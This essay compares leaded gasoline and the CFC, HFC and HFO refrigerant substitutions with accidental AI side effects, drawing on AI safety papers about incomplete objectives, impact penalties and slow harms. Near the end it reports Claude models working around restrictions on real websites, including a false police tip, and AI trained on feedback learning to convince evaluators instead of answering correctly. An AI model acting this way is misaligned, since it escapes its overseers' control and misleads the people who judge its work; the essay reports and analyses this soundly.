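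In 2024 Congress told the FAA to work toward ending leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2032 in Alaska. Existing unleaded grades suit many smaller engines, but high-performance engines need more octane, and the FAA has concluded that no unleaded fuel can directly replace leaded 100LL. Three companies have candidate fuels, but none supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, which raises the risk that a pilot will fill up with the wrong one, according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*. Every plane will need at least a new fuel placard and a logbook entry, and some will need engine changes.

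A delay is quite possible because the agency has not set a firm schedule for the national changeover, and its deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, called the 2030 date "aggressive". But the American market's only supplier of tetraethyl lead has said it will eventually stop making it, so a loss of supply could also force the changeover.

Without lead, fuel must get its octane from other ingredients. Obvious options include manganese, aromatics and relatives of MTBE. The FAA tests the toxicity of the candidate fuels and their exhaust, as well as how the fuels perform in engines.

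### HCFCs and HFCs

Refrigerant makers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen as well as chlorine, so hydroxyl breaks down most of the gas before it reaches the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do not contribute to the cycles that destroy ozone. But they absorb heat radiation from the ground, and many last for years in the atmosphere.

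| Refrigerant | Type | Ozone depletion (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming potential (CO₂ = 1) | Atmospheric lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CFC | 1 | 10,200 | 102 years |
| HCFC-22 | HCFC | 0.055 | 1,960 | About 12 years |
| R-134a | HFC | 0 | 1,300 | About 14 years |
| R-1234yf | HFO | 0 | Less than 1 | About 11 days |

The warming potential compares the warming from a kilogram of gas over 100 years with the warming from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A car that leaks a kilogram of R-134a therefore does as much damage to the climate as 1.3 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 10.2 tons for CFC-12. (The table's values come from different editions of the UN climate panel's reports, which differ by about a fifth.)

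Governments knew that HCFCs damaged ozone and treated them as a temporary replacement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that governments added HCFCs to the treaty's controls in 1992. Industry was still switching to them at the time. Developing countries are allowed to make very small amounts for ordinary uses until 2040.

HFCs had no such end date for almost thirty years, although experts knew about their warming effect from the start. In 1987, Mark McLinden and David Didion wrote that a refrigerant should not contribute to greenhouse warming, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020). But replacing CFCs was more urgent, and people in the field considered the warming potential of HFCs "low enough". A 1998 review of possible alternatives did not mention warming potential.

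The judgment was reasonable for each kilogram, but air conditioning was spreading quickly. Guus Velders and colleagues later projected that, without controls, HFCs would warm the world by 0.28 to 0.52 °C by 2100. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to eventually cut HFCs by 85%, which Velders estimated would limit the warming they cause to 0.06 °C. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

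The remaining cut is large. In 2015 the average warming potential of refrigerants in use, weighted by tonnage, was 1,768. An 85% reduction means:

1,768 × 0.15 ≈ 265

That assumes the world uses no more refrigerant than in 2015. If it uses twice as much, the average has to fall to about 133.

### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which hydroxyl attacks quickly. The best known is R-1234yf, now common in car air conditioners. Albert Henne, who had worked on CFC-12 with Midgley, reported making R-1234yf in 1946 for a study of the distances between atoms.

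When the refrigerant R-1234yf breaks down, almost every molecule becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The two compounds have nearly the same molecular weight, so a kilogram of the refrigerant produces about a kilogram of the acid. R-134a also forms TFA, but less of it and over years instead of days. Rain carries the acid into rivers, groundwater and crops. No known natural process breaks it down at a meaningful rate, so it accumulates in the environment as people release more.

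Scientists have known since the 1990s that refrigerants produce TFA, but they disagree about how much it matters. The ozone treaty's panel on environmental effects has repeatedly judged the risk to people and ecosystems minimal for this century, because expected concentrations are far below those that harm laboratory animals and most aquatic life. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 that this comparison misses the main danger, which is that TFA levels are rising in water, plants and human blood, and nobody will be able to remove it if it later proves harmful. In 2025 the European chemicals agency consulted on a German proposal to classify TFA as harmful to unborn children, based partly on malformed eyes in rabbits whose mothers had received large doses.

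Government agencies disagree about how much of the acid is acceptable in drinking water. Germany's environment agency set a guideline of 60 micrograms per litre in 2020, while the Dutch health institute arrived at 2.2, partly by comparing the acid with more toxic fluorine compounds. European tap water often contains around 1 microgram per litre. Besides refrigerants, some pesticides and medicines also break down into the acid. The evidence so far does not show harm at present levels, but the acid's persistence is a sound reason for concern, more so for R-1234yf than for HFOs that produce little of it.

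### Leaks from the factories

The ozone treaty's exemption for feedstock covers the raw materials of some of the replacements. In the early 1990s a technical panel advised governments that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of what they produced. It also expected feedstock use to decline, because carbon tetrachloride was mainly used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to disappear. In Winn (2026), *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, the atmospheric scientist Luke Western says the low figure seemed believable because companies that let feedstock escape would be "leaking their profits". But a company saves money by stopping a leak only when the lost gas is worth more than the repair costs.

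Reimann and colleagues found that both assumptions had failed. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the usual loss is about 3.6%. If the mix of chemicals had stayed the same, emissions would now be far above what the panel's leak rate implied for 2000:

2.63 × (3.6 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 19 times

The mix did change, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

The first clue was carbon tetrachloride. Governments had banned it for ordinary uses by 2010, yet air measurements showed that tens of thousands of tons still escaped every year. Leaks of 0.5%, old landfills and by-product emissions from plastics plants could not account for that much. Researchers eventually raised the estimated loss to 4.3%, with 2% escaping during production and 2.3% during use as feedstock. For the other chemicals, they compared emissions inferred from the air with the production that countries reported,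 and got 2 to 4%. A separate estimate, built up from stages of the process, fell within that range:

2.5% in production + 0.5% in distribution + 0.6% in conversion = 3.6%

Reimann and colleagues then projected emissions to 2100 under three assumptions. For each one, they calculated when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere, weighted by their effect on ozone, would return to their 1980 level.

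| Losses from 2024 onward | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% for most feedstocks | 2066 |
| 3.6%, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 2073 (2072 to 2077) |

The delay is therefore about 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. The main projection assumes that growth in feedstock production slows or stops for most of the chemicals. If production kept growing at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over 10 years. Another uncertainty is halon-1301, which is used to make an insecticide and some medicines and destroys ten times as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. One estimate puts its losses at 26%, which would add four more years. However, the factories could not have cut their leaks immediately in 2024, so part of the 7-year delay was already unavoidable when the study appeared in April 2026.

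By 2050, the extra emissions would also warm the climate about as much as 300 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* compares that to the current emissions of a country such as France.

Carbon tetrachloride causes most of the delay, and demand for it is growing mainly because factories use it to make HFOs. The effect on R-1234yf is easy to estimate. In a common manufacturing route, each molecule of the refrigerant starts from one molecule of carbon tetrachloride, which weighs 154 units to the refrigerant's 114. With no waste in the reactions, a kilogram of R-1234yf takes 1.35 kg of carbon tetrachloride, and a 4.3% loss is 0.058 kg. Carbon tetrachloride has a warming potential of 2,200 and destroys 1.1 times as much ozone as CFC-11, so:

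warming = 0.058 × 2,200 ≈ 128 kg of carbon dioxide

ozone depletion = 0.058 × 1.1 ≈ 0.064 kg of CFC-11

By this estimate, making a kilogram of the "ozone-safe" refrigerant does slightly more damage to ozone than releasing a kilogram of HCFC-22. Its climate effect is over 100 times the usual figure, but only a tenth of R-134a's. Plants with equipment that leaks less would do much less harm, and other manufacturing routes avoid carbon tetrachloride.

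Battery makers add to the demand for feedstock because electric car batteries contain a plastic made from HCFC-142b. Reimann and colleagues expect production of HCFC-142b to grow by 6% a year until 2034. Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole and worked on the study, told Winn that chemical companies are usually willing to switch to other raw materials. But EIA International, the campaign group that exposed Chinese foam makers' use of CFC-11, reports that before the study appeared, governments had spent hours in tense talks on feedstocks without reaching a decision.

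### A search with more criteria

From 2012, a team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used computers to look for refrigerants that would damage neither the ozone layer nor the climate. McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*, began with PubChem, a public database of chemical structures that includes molecules nobody has ever made.

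| Filter | Molecules left |
|---|---|
| All structures in the database | More than 60 million |
| At most 18 atoms, from eight elements only | 184,000 |
| Suitable critical temperature; warming potential below 1,000 | 138 |
| Stable, not known to be very toxic, efficient and compact enough | 27 |

The critical temperature is the temperature above which no pressure can turn a gas into a liquid. The eight elements are those Midgley's group had picked from the periodic table.

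The 60 million figure overstates how thorough the search was. Limits on size and elements removed 99.7% of the structures before the team estimated any properties, leaving 184,000 to evaluate. Those limits are sensible, because large molecules make poor refrigerants. McLinden and Huber later gave a total of 29 fluids, after adding one because of new toxicity data and another because companies were interested in it. Their list also includes carbon dioxide, which fails the temperature filter.

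An earlier run had applied stricter filters, including automatic ones for toxicity and flammability, and left only about a dozen candidates. The team dropped those two filters to avoid losing useful fluids too early. It then tried EPA software for predicting toxicity, which rated perfluoroisobutene, an extremely poisonous gas, as safer than R-134a. The researchers ended up reading the published evidence on each candidate themselves. For the less familiar molecules, they could establish only that nobody had documented high toxicity. The fluid R-1225ye(Z) had seemed safe in short tests but proved toxic over longer exposure.

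This search was much better than the one of 1928. The team screened for warming, and it allowed chlorine and bromine only because a molecule that breaks down quickly might do almost no harm to ozone. The search used more criteria, but its objectives were still narrow. None of the filters covered what a molecule turns into after it breaks down or what escapes from the factory that makes it. Those are the two main complaints about HFOs, which were the largest group among the 27.

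All the good candidates for small air conditioners were at least slightly flammable. *Tradeoffs and Compatibilities of Chemical Properties in CpHqFrOs System* (Okamoto, 2019) reports a separate screening of 10,163 molecules that also found only a few possibilities, because improving one property tends to worsen another. Manufacturers can suppress flammability by blending in HFCs, but the nonflammable blends on the industry's standard list in 2020 had warming potentials of about 540 or more, twice the average that the Kigali cuts require. Safety committees have therefore begun to allow refrigerants that burn slowly, although nonflammability was one of the requirements Kettering gave Midgley.

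The search also found six molecules that nobody had publicly proposed as refrigerants. Two of them would perform about as well as propane, and McLinden and colleagues ask why anyone would accept the new molecules' unknown risks when propane's are familiar. In 1922, dealers were already advertising propane as the "odorless safety refrigerant".

### Did the substitutions reduce total harm?

Most of the replacements did much less harm than the chemicals they replaced. Benzene from gasoline may have caused dozens of cases of leukemia a year in the United States, while lead lowered the IQ of children born in the late 1960s by an average of nearly six points. HCFC-22 destroys about a twentieth as much ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs. Replacing CFC-12 with R-134a in cars ended the damage to ozone from leaks and cut the warming from each kilogram by a factor of nearly eight. Velders and colleagues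 estimated that the ozone treaty had delayed climate change by 7 to 12 years, even though many of the replacements are themselves greenhouse gases. Waiting for harmless substitutes would have prolonged the use of lead and CFCs.

Some substitutions caused very little trouble. Propane and butane, which replaced CFCs in many spray cans, are flammable, but they remain in the air for only days or weeks.

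However, being less harmful than leaded gasoline or CFC-12 is a low standard, and a fairer test compares each replacement with the best alternative available at the time. In 1993 a German company began selling refrigerators that ran on propane and isobutane, with so little gas that the fire risk was small. Manufacturers that chose R-134a for kitchen refrigerators after that were using a refrigerant with a global warming potential of 1,300, when they could have used one with a potential in the single digits. HFCs are easier to defend in home air conditioners, which hold much more refrigerant, so a flammable one would be more dangerous. The NIST team found no nonflammable alternative that would fit existing designs. MTBE compares worst with its alternatives, since ethanol could have supplied the oxygen that Congress wanted in gasoline, and double-walled tanks would have prevented many of the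 leaks.

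## What the two cases suggest about AI side effects

The refrigerant search that began at NIST in 2012 checked for harms that Midgley's group never considered, but still missed breakdown products and factory leaks. A more capable designer might miss less. Some AI safety writers go further and argue that an AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. If they are right, the main dangers are misuse and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Midgley's group is an awkward precedent for this view because its members were very good at what they were trying to do.

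### The competence claim

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a well-known version of the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He was responding to scenarios where someone tells an AI to keep the water behind a dam at a set level, and it floods a town to do so. Pinker objected that such an AI would have to be brilliant enough to remake the world and yet make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argued that balancing conflicting goals and working out what people mean are part of intelligence. He added that engineers test a technology before they use it and keep adjusting it afterward.

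This is a good argument about harms caused by misunderstanding, but the harm from CFCs did not come from one. Kettering wanted a cheap gas that would not burn or poison people, and Midgley understood the request and found such a gas. The group also tested it on animals before anyone sold it. But both men lacked knowledge of the upper atmosphere, and understanding a request perfectly does not supply facts that nobody has.

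Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more careful version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They distinguish misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from mistakes, in which the AI does not know that harm will follow. For example, an AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so they should become rarer as AI improves, and ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of the serious ones. They therefore judge severe harm significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

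They allow two exceptions. One is military use, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The other is scientific research, where an AI might develop a harmful technology without realizing it. They imagine asking an AI for a new compound that turns out to have destructive properties. Even perfect insight into the AI's knowledge would not reveal the danger, because the AI did not know about it.

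CFC-12 closely fits the second exception, but it also fits the paper's category of "structural risks", which are harms that nobody intends and that build up over a long time. The paper defines a mistake as a short series of outputs that directly causes harm. A few chemists chose CFC-12 quickly, but the damage came from decades of sales. The paper leaves both mistakes and structural risks out of its scope, which is reasonable for a plan to prevent misuse and misalignment. But its case for worrying less about mistakes depends on testing and safety engineering, which work best on harms that appear soon.

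*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence, and points out that a remedy for one can worsen the other. Making a model more accurate reduces its errors but also makes it more effective if its goals are bad. Midgley's refrigerant does not fit neatly into either category, because the group was highly competent at everything on its list but did not know about a harm that the list left out.

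There is also experimental evidence on how AI errors change with capability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models each task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer models reasoned or acted on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. They tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behavior, and that steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

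Their results count against the idea that greater capability will prevent accidents, although the models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now well behind the best. Erratic errors are a different problem from Midgley's, however. If 30 teams of good chemists had repeated the 1928 search with the same list and the same knowledge, most would probably have chosen CFC-12, because so few compounds met the requirements. Nearly all of their error would have been bias. Comparing several attempts helps catch erratic errors, but here the agreement would only have made everyone more confident.

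Writers who mention Midgley when discussing new technology mostly draw lessons about people. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists him among experts who convinced themselves that something dangerous was safe, and compares them with the people now building AI. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) uses leaded gasoline as one of three analogies for AI risk. *Is Technology our Enemy?* (Bocconi University) includes leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons in a list of inventions that "bite back", and warns that nobody has the scientific models needed to estimate AI's unintended effects.

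Johnson (2023), in the *New York Times Magazine*, calls the public risk of leaded gasoline a "known unknown", because everyone knew lead was poisonous but not whether traces of it did harm. He calls the risk from CFCs an "unknown unknown", which he finds more worrying. This is the distinction that matters most for the competence claim, because a more knowledgeable designer would have had a better chance of avoiding the harm from CFCs, but it is less clear that knowledge would have prevented the harm from lead.

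### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the term "side effect" for this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If a vase is in its path and its reward depends only on the box, the robot may well knock the vase over. They pointed out that an objective covering only one part of the world implicitly treats everything else as worthless.

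Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Lowering an omitted attribute doesn't hurt the AI's performance on its objective and frees resources for the included ones. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute therefore ends up at its lowest possible value.

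Their example is a system that recommends posts to users, with four attributes that include advertising revenue and the well-being of the community. A version with two attributes and simpler numbers shows how the theorem works. Suppose that:

well-being = 10 − revenue² ÷ 10

total value = revenue + well-being

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
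| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

The AI's objective counts only revenue. A weak system that can raise revenue only to 5 leaves people better off than before, but a stronger one that reaches 20 leaves them much worse off, because all of its extra competence goes into raising revenue.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being could not go below zero, revenue would stop at 10 and the total would be no lower than at the start. Second, the losses must eventually grow faster than the gains. If each unit of revenue always reduced well-being by half a unit, the total would keep rising. The formal condition is that the set of possible states with at least a given total value is compact, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. When both assumptions hold, an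 AI that keeps improving any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push total value below its starting level, and the lower the omitted attribute can go, the worse the outcome.

The theorem fits the search for a refrigerant fairly well. CFC-12 was safe in a kitchen because it was so unreactive, and it reached the ozone layer for the same reason. A harder search for an unreactive gas would have favored CFC-12 even more. But the harm became global because production of the same molecule grew from 545 tons in 1931 to 473,000 tons in 1974, not because the search intensified.

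The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective, whereas Midgley's laboratory added to its list whenever a fault threatened sales. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend something similar. They prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly revise the objective to cover what currently matters most, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for them to react. In their model, people can see the state of the world at each revision. That condition failed with CFCs, because ozone in the upper stratosphere declined for years before anyone could observe it.

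A nearly complete objective can still be far from safe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an AI earns a reward of *M* for reaching a goal, then must make a long trip back before it can try again. Its designers mistakenly also give it *M*/20 for every step it spends at a halfway stage. If each full trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of *M*/100 per step. Waiting at the halfway stage earns five times as much, so the AI's best strategy is to stay there and never reach the goal.

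These proofs show that competence can make an incomplete objective more dangerous, but not how often real systems meet the assumptions. Pinker could fairly reply that a sensible AI would not treat a list of requirements as complete. That reply is strongest for omissions any sensible person would notice, such as the vase.

### How slow harms get through testing

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people can usually fix a problem if they can see it and try again, so the most dangerous problems are those where this process fails. He begins with two widely discussed causes of failure: an AI that improves too suddenly for anyone to respond, and an AI that hides its faults. A long delay between cause and harm can also make the process fail, even when neither of these is present.

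Suppose a new product has 100 possible harms that take an average of six months to appear and 10 that take an average of 45 years. Its maker runs trials for three years and fixes everything that goes wrong. If each harm is equally likely to appear at any moment, the share still hidden is e^(−years of testing ÷ average delay), which gives:

quick harms left = 100 × e^(−3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.25

slow harms left = 10 × e^(−3 ÷ 45) ≈ 9.4

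Slow harms were 9% of the total before testing and are 97% of what remains. The product is still much safer than it was, but three years without trouble provide very little evidence about the harms that are left. Similarly, Midgley's laboratory dealt with the engine deposits from leaded gasoline, which showed up quickly, but not with the harm to children.

Training an AI on human feedback has a related weakness, because people can reward only what they can judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. If evaluators can miss an error in an answer they are reading, they are even less likely to penalize one whose effects will take decades to appear.

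Delay can also lead a well-informed system to accept a harm. Many AI systems that learn from rewards use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later results count for less. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a loss of 100 that occurs after 45 years, roughly the time from Midgley's announcement of CFC-12 to the first warning about ozone, counts as:

100 × 0.95^45 ≈ 10

Now suppose the product that causes this loss also provides a benefit of 1 in each of the 45 years, starting immediately.

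| Yearly discount factor | Benefits | Loss | Benefits minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 45 | 100 | −55 |
| 0.99 | 36.4 | 63.6 | −27.2 |
| 0.97 | 24.9 | 25.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 18.0 | 9.9 | +8.1 |

At 0.95 the system should approve the product, even though the undiscounted loss is more than twice the benefits. Greater competence would not change that decision, because the system has predicted the loss correctly but gives it little weight.

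Real AI systems usually apply discount factors to steps in a task, not to years, and an agent whose training ends with each task may give later events no weight unless its instructions or training lead it to consider them. Discounting also does not explain the CFC case, because nobody in 1930 had predicted a loss to discount. It is more relevant to leaded gasoline, because the federal committee had warned in 1926 that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and the companies had immediate sales to weigh against a distant and uncertain harm.

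### Would a penalty on impact have caught CFCs?

One proposed remedy is to penalize an AI for changing the world more than its task requires:

score = task reward − *β* × impact

Here *β* is the weight given to the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to measure an AI's impact by comparing the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed. They also prove that people are sure to gain if an AI can improve its objective without changing any attribute the objective does not mention, but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

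A penalty of this kind would protect the vase. Whether it would have stopped CFC-12 depends on how the designer measured impact. The whole output of 1931 would have added at most about one molecule of CFC-12 per 40 trillion molecules of air, a tiny change in absolute terms. The relative change was enormous because the air had contained no CFC-12 before, but the same would be true of any new synthetic chemical that escapes, so a relative measure could not have singled out the dangerous one.

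A penalty on changes that people cannot undo would have worked better. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring how far an agent's actions put previously reachable states of the world out of reach. Chemists in 1930 did not know that CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air, but they knew that it reacted with almost nothing and that nobody could collect it once it had leaked. They could have given it a high penalty for those reasons without knowing anything about ozone. But the penalty would also have favored gases that break down quickly, such as propane and sulfur dioxide, and more people would have died in fires or from leaks while manufacturers looked for something better.

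Deciding whose actions to count is also difficult. Midgley's group made only a few grams of the gas at first, and almost all later releases came from other people's factories, refrigerators and spray cans. A penalty that covered only the search would have been close to zero. To include the later releases, the designer would have had to forecast decades of sales, including those of the spray cans that Kettering called "unforeseen".

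Leaded gasoline would have been an easier case. Simple arithmetic would have shown that thousands of tons of lead, a known poison, were going into fuel each year, and even a crude penalty would have covered that. But the companies would have had to choose a high *β*, and they had strong financial reasons not to.

### What a capable AI could do better

A capable AI would have some advantages over Midgley's group. If trained on the whole scientific literature, it might have connected the scattered facts that, by the mid-1930s, pointed to a threat to ozone. It could not have calculated the damage, but it could have listed the missing measurements, and a company or government could have paid for them while production was still small.

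Someone would still have needed to ask about side effects. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world, but it is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have pointed this out if anyone had asked. This particular failure looks fairly easy to prevent, since users could routinely ask such questions and developers could train models to mention serious dangers unprompted. Shah and colleagues suggest that a human overseer could ask an AI to describe the main side effects of its plan.

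An honest answer from an AI would be useful even if the AI did not know the side effects. If someone had asked in 1930 what happened to leaked CFC-12, the correct answer would have been that nobody knew and that no known process near the ground would remove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply to an AI that treats such a gap in its knowledge as a reason to stop and consult people, because that AI is no longer pursuing a fixed objective.

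People can also foresee some dangers long before a technology exists. Shah and colleagues mention mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. An AI doing biological research might have created it without understanding the risks, but scientists published a detailed warning in 2024, before anyone had made such an organism. They did much better here than with CFCs, though nobody knows how many dangers scientists have not yet noticed.

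AI could speed up detection too. The evidence of CFC-12 in the 1951 solar records from Jungfraujoch went unnoticed for about 75 years, and software that searched old records for unexpected patterns might find such evidence much sooner. The software would still need suitable measurements, and hardly any existed for the upper stratosphere in the 1950s or for small amounts of lead in blood before the late 1960s.

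Another reply is that slow harms leave people time to correct them. Shah and colleagues include this in their definition of structural risks, and Bocconi University concludes that humans "learn, adapt, and correct". The response to ozone loss supports this view, since the world stopped most CFC production before the losses became catastrophic. Neither CFCs nor leaded gasoline ended civilization, so the two cases cannot show that a side effect could.

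The time available is useful only if the harm can be reversed. Closing a factory does not remove the CFC-12 already in the air, and removing lead from gasoline did not restore the intelligence of people who had grown up breathing it. Unlike either product, AI software can be changed or withdrawn in a day, but it can also reach most of its users within months, whereas production of CFC-12 took more than forty years to peak.

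Bocconi University also argues that global harms are harder to correct than local ones, because countries have to agree, and it classes leaded gasoline as a local harm. The dates suggest that this difference matters less than one might expect. Richer countries stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses nine years after the Montreal Protocol. Any country could have banned leaded gasoline on its own, yet some cars were still using it 45 years after an American court upheld limits on it. The number of producers and the cost of substitutes probably mattered at least as much as whether the harm was local or global.

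The comparison between leaded gasoline and accidental AI harm is also weaker because the companies knew that lead was a poison, that workers had died and that other remedies for knock existed. An AI advising Kettering in 1925 could have told him little about the basic danger that Hamilton and Henderson had not already said. This partly supports the competence claim, because the harm was not simply an accident that more knowledge would have prevented. But nobody at General Motors set out to poison children. People accepted a risk they had not measured because they wanted the product, and a highly capable AI working for the same owners could help them do that faster.

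The competence claim is therefore most convincing for errors that appear quickly and someone can check. It is weaker for a new material or technology whose effects depend on unknown facts, and weaker still when the people in charge already know of a danger and choose to discount it.

### Fast errors and slow social effects

Most recent accidents with AI agents have been the fast kind. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described one case that month in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and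 report this.

These incidents show that a capable system can still do things its developer did not want. But they are poor evidence about delayed harm, because each one happened quickly and left a record that connected the action to a particular model, whereas no such record could have connected the lead in one child's blood to a particular car. Anthropic could investigate the incidents, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

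The effect of AI on jobs is much closer to the problem that lead researchers faced. Three studies published in 2026 looked for an effect on young workers:

| Study | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August | United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France, October | France | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not clearly fallen |
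| Statistics Canada, reported by Head Topics in November | Canada | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The studies cover different countries and measure different things, so their findings do not flatly contradict one another. For example, a company can hire fewer young people without reducing its total staff if fewer of its older workers leave. But the findings do not establish how much of the change AI caused.

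Suppose youth hiring falls by 15% in jobs exposed to AI and by 10% in others. Comparing the two groups would suggest that AI reduced hiring in the exposed jobs by 5 percentage points. If AI also reduced hiring in the other jobs by 4 points, its true effect on the exposed jobs was 9 points. If higher interest rates reduced hiring in the exposed jobs by 3 points more than in the others, AI's effect was 2 points. Kehoe's study had the first problem, because he compared people who worked around cars with "normal" subjects who breathed the same city air. As AI spreads to more occupations, researchers will find it harder to identify workers it has not affected.

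Some researchers think that effects like these could add up to a catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, each replacement may look sensible, but institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to object. This could happen without any AI seeking power or malfunctioning. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

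Such accumulative risks are the closest AI counterpart to leaded gasoline and CFCs, because the harm would come from the combined effect of many useful products. They are also a reason to doubt that slow harms leave time for correction. Ozone depletion did not weaken the governments that met in Montreal, but in Kulveit's account people lose influence over their institutions as the problem grows. A milder precedent is the lead industry, which for decades paid for most of the research that might have shown its product was harmful.

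The evidence for accumulative AI risk is still much weaker than the evidence about CFCs was in 1974. Molina and Rowland had not observed any ozone loss, but their theory made a specific prediction that other scientists could test with balloons within about a year. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe plausible mechanisms, but economists would need equally specific predictions to test them. One such prediction would be how far workers' share of national income should fall as AI takes over a given share of their tasks.
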